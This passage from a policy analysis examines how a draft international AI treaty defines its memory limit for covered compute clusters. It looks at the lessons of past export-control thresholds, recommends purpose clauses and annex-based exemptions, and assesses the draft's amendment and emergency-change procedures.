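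Numbers can become outdated as quickly as names. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit repeatedly, including three times in 2000, when the limit reached 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. The government kept using this measure until 2006.

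As desktops gain memory, a cap of 1,280 GB will cover more harmless owners, which is a reason to raise it. However, better training methods will make smaller models more capable, and that is a reason to lower the cap. Adding a minimum processing speed to the definition helps exclude desktops for a while, but their processors are getting faster too.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. It also says there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work, and that US agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Still, adding a purpose clause to a treaty would have very little downside. The clause could read: "The purpose of this limit is to prevent an undeclared site from holding the training state of a model with more than about 80 billion parameters,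 in any kind of memory."

The MIRI draft states the purpose of its memory limit, but in the wrong place. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the limit is there to prevent illicit distributed training, while the article gives only the number. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters consider a treaty's purpose along with the ordinary meaning of its words, so a purpose clause in the text would help them with an unclear case such as the GH200. The clause wouldn't help with graphics cards if the text plainly said "HBM", as the case of the MP3 player shows.

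A stronger safeguard is to count every kind of memory unless an annex exempts it. New kinds would then count from the day they went on sale, and the manufacturer would have to justify an exemption. Note 1.b of the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule already does this for DRAM bandwidth. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, so a state can't escape it by inventing a new one.

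### Changing the definition under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues provide three ways to change the treaty:

| Type of change | Who makes it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to a technical definition | The technical body, through its Director-General | Unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it |
| Emergency change | The Director-General alone, if waiting would pose a security risk | Immediately, for 30 days; after that it needs the Council's approval |
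| Amendment to the articles | The Executive Council | When all its members agree |

The emergency power covers the limits on training operations, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. It doesn't mention the kinds of memory that count. The Director-General could argue that adding GDDR changes the "size" of covered clusters, but a government could reasonably disagree. Lowering the memory limit would clearly be allowed, but it wouldn't help under definition A, because 32 graphics cards with no HBM count as zero whether the limit is 1,280 GB or 100 GB.

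The Director-General could lower the compute limit instead. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible future limit. That would cover the graphics cards, the MI325X server and the CS-3 under every definition of memory, but the eight-chip H100 server would be exactly at the limit and still exempt. *The Closing Window* (2026) also considers covering smaller clusters as the next step if a memory limit proves insufficient, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

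Thirty days is also short for a change that affects hardware, because an emergency change could expire before an owner had moved any machines. The draft's 120-day deadline for moving covered clusters runs from the treaty's entry into force, and the draft sets no separate period for machines that a later change brings in. A workable version would add "the kinds of memory that count" to the emergency list, require owners to declare affected machines within the 30 days, and not require them to move the machines until the Council had approved the change.

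The draft also requires a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues accept that this may be too slow. National regulators can act much faster once they have decided what to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new controls on 15 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster reports that they took effect on 19 November. But the bureau took a year to replace the connection-speed limit that NVIDIA had designed around, even though it didn't need another government's consent.

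Under the draft, either the United States or China could veto an ordinary change. NVIDIA, an American company, makes the graphics cards on the list, and workshops in China rebuild them, so both governments could have reasons to object to counting GDDR later. If the original treaty leaves out a kind of memory, the technical body may not be able to add it.
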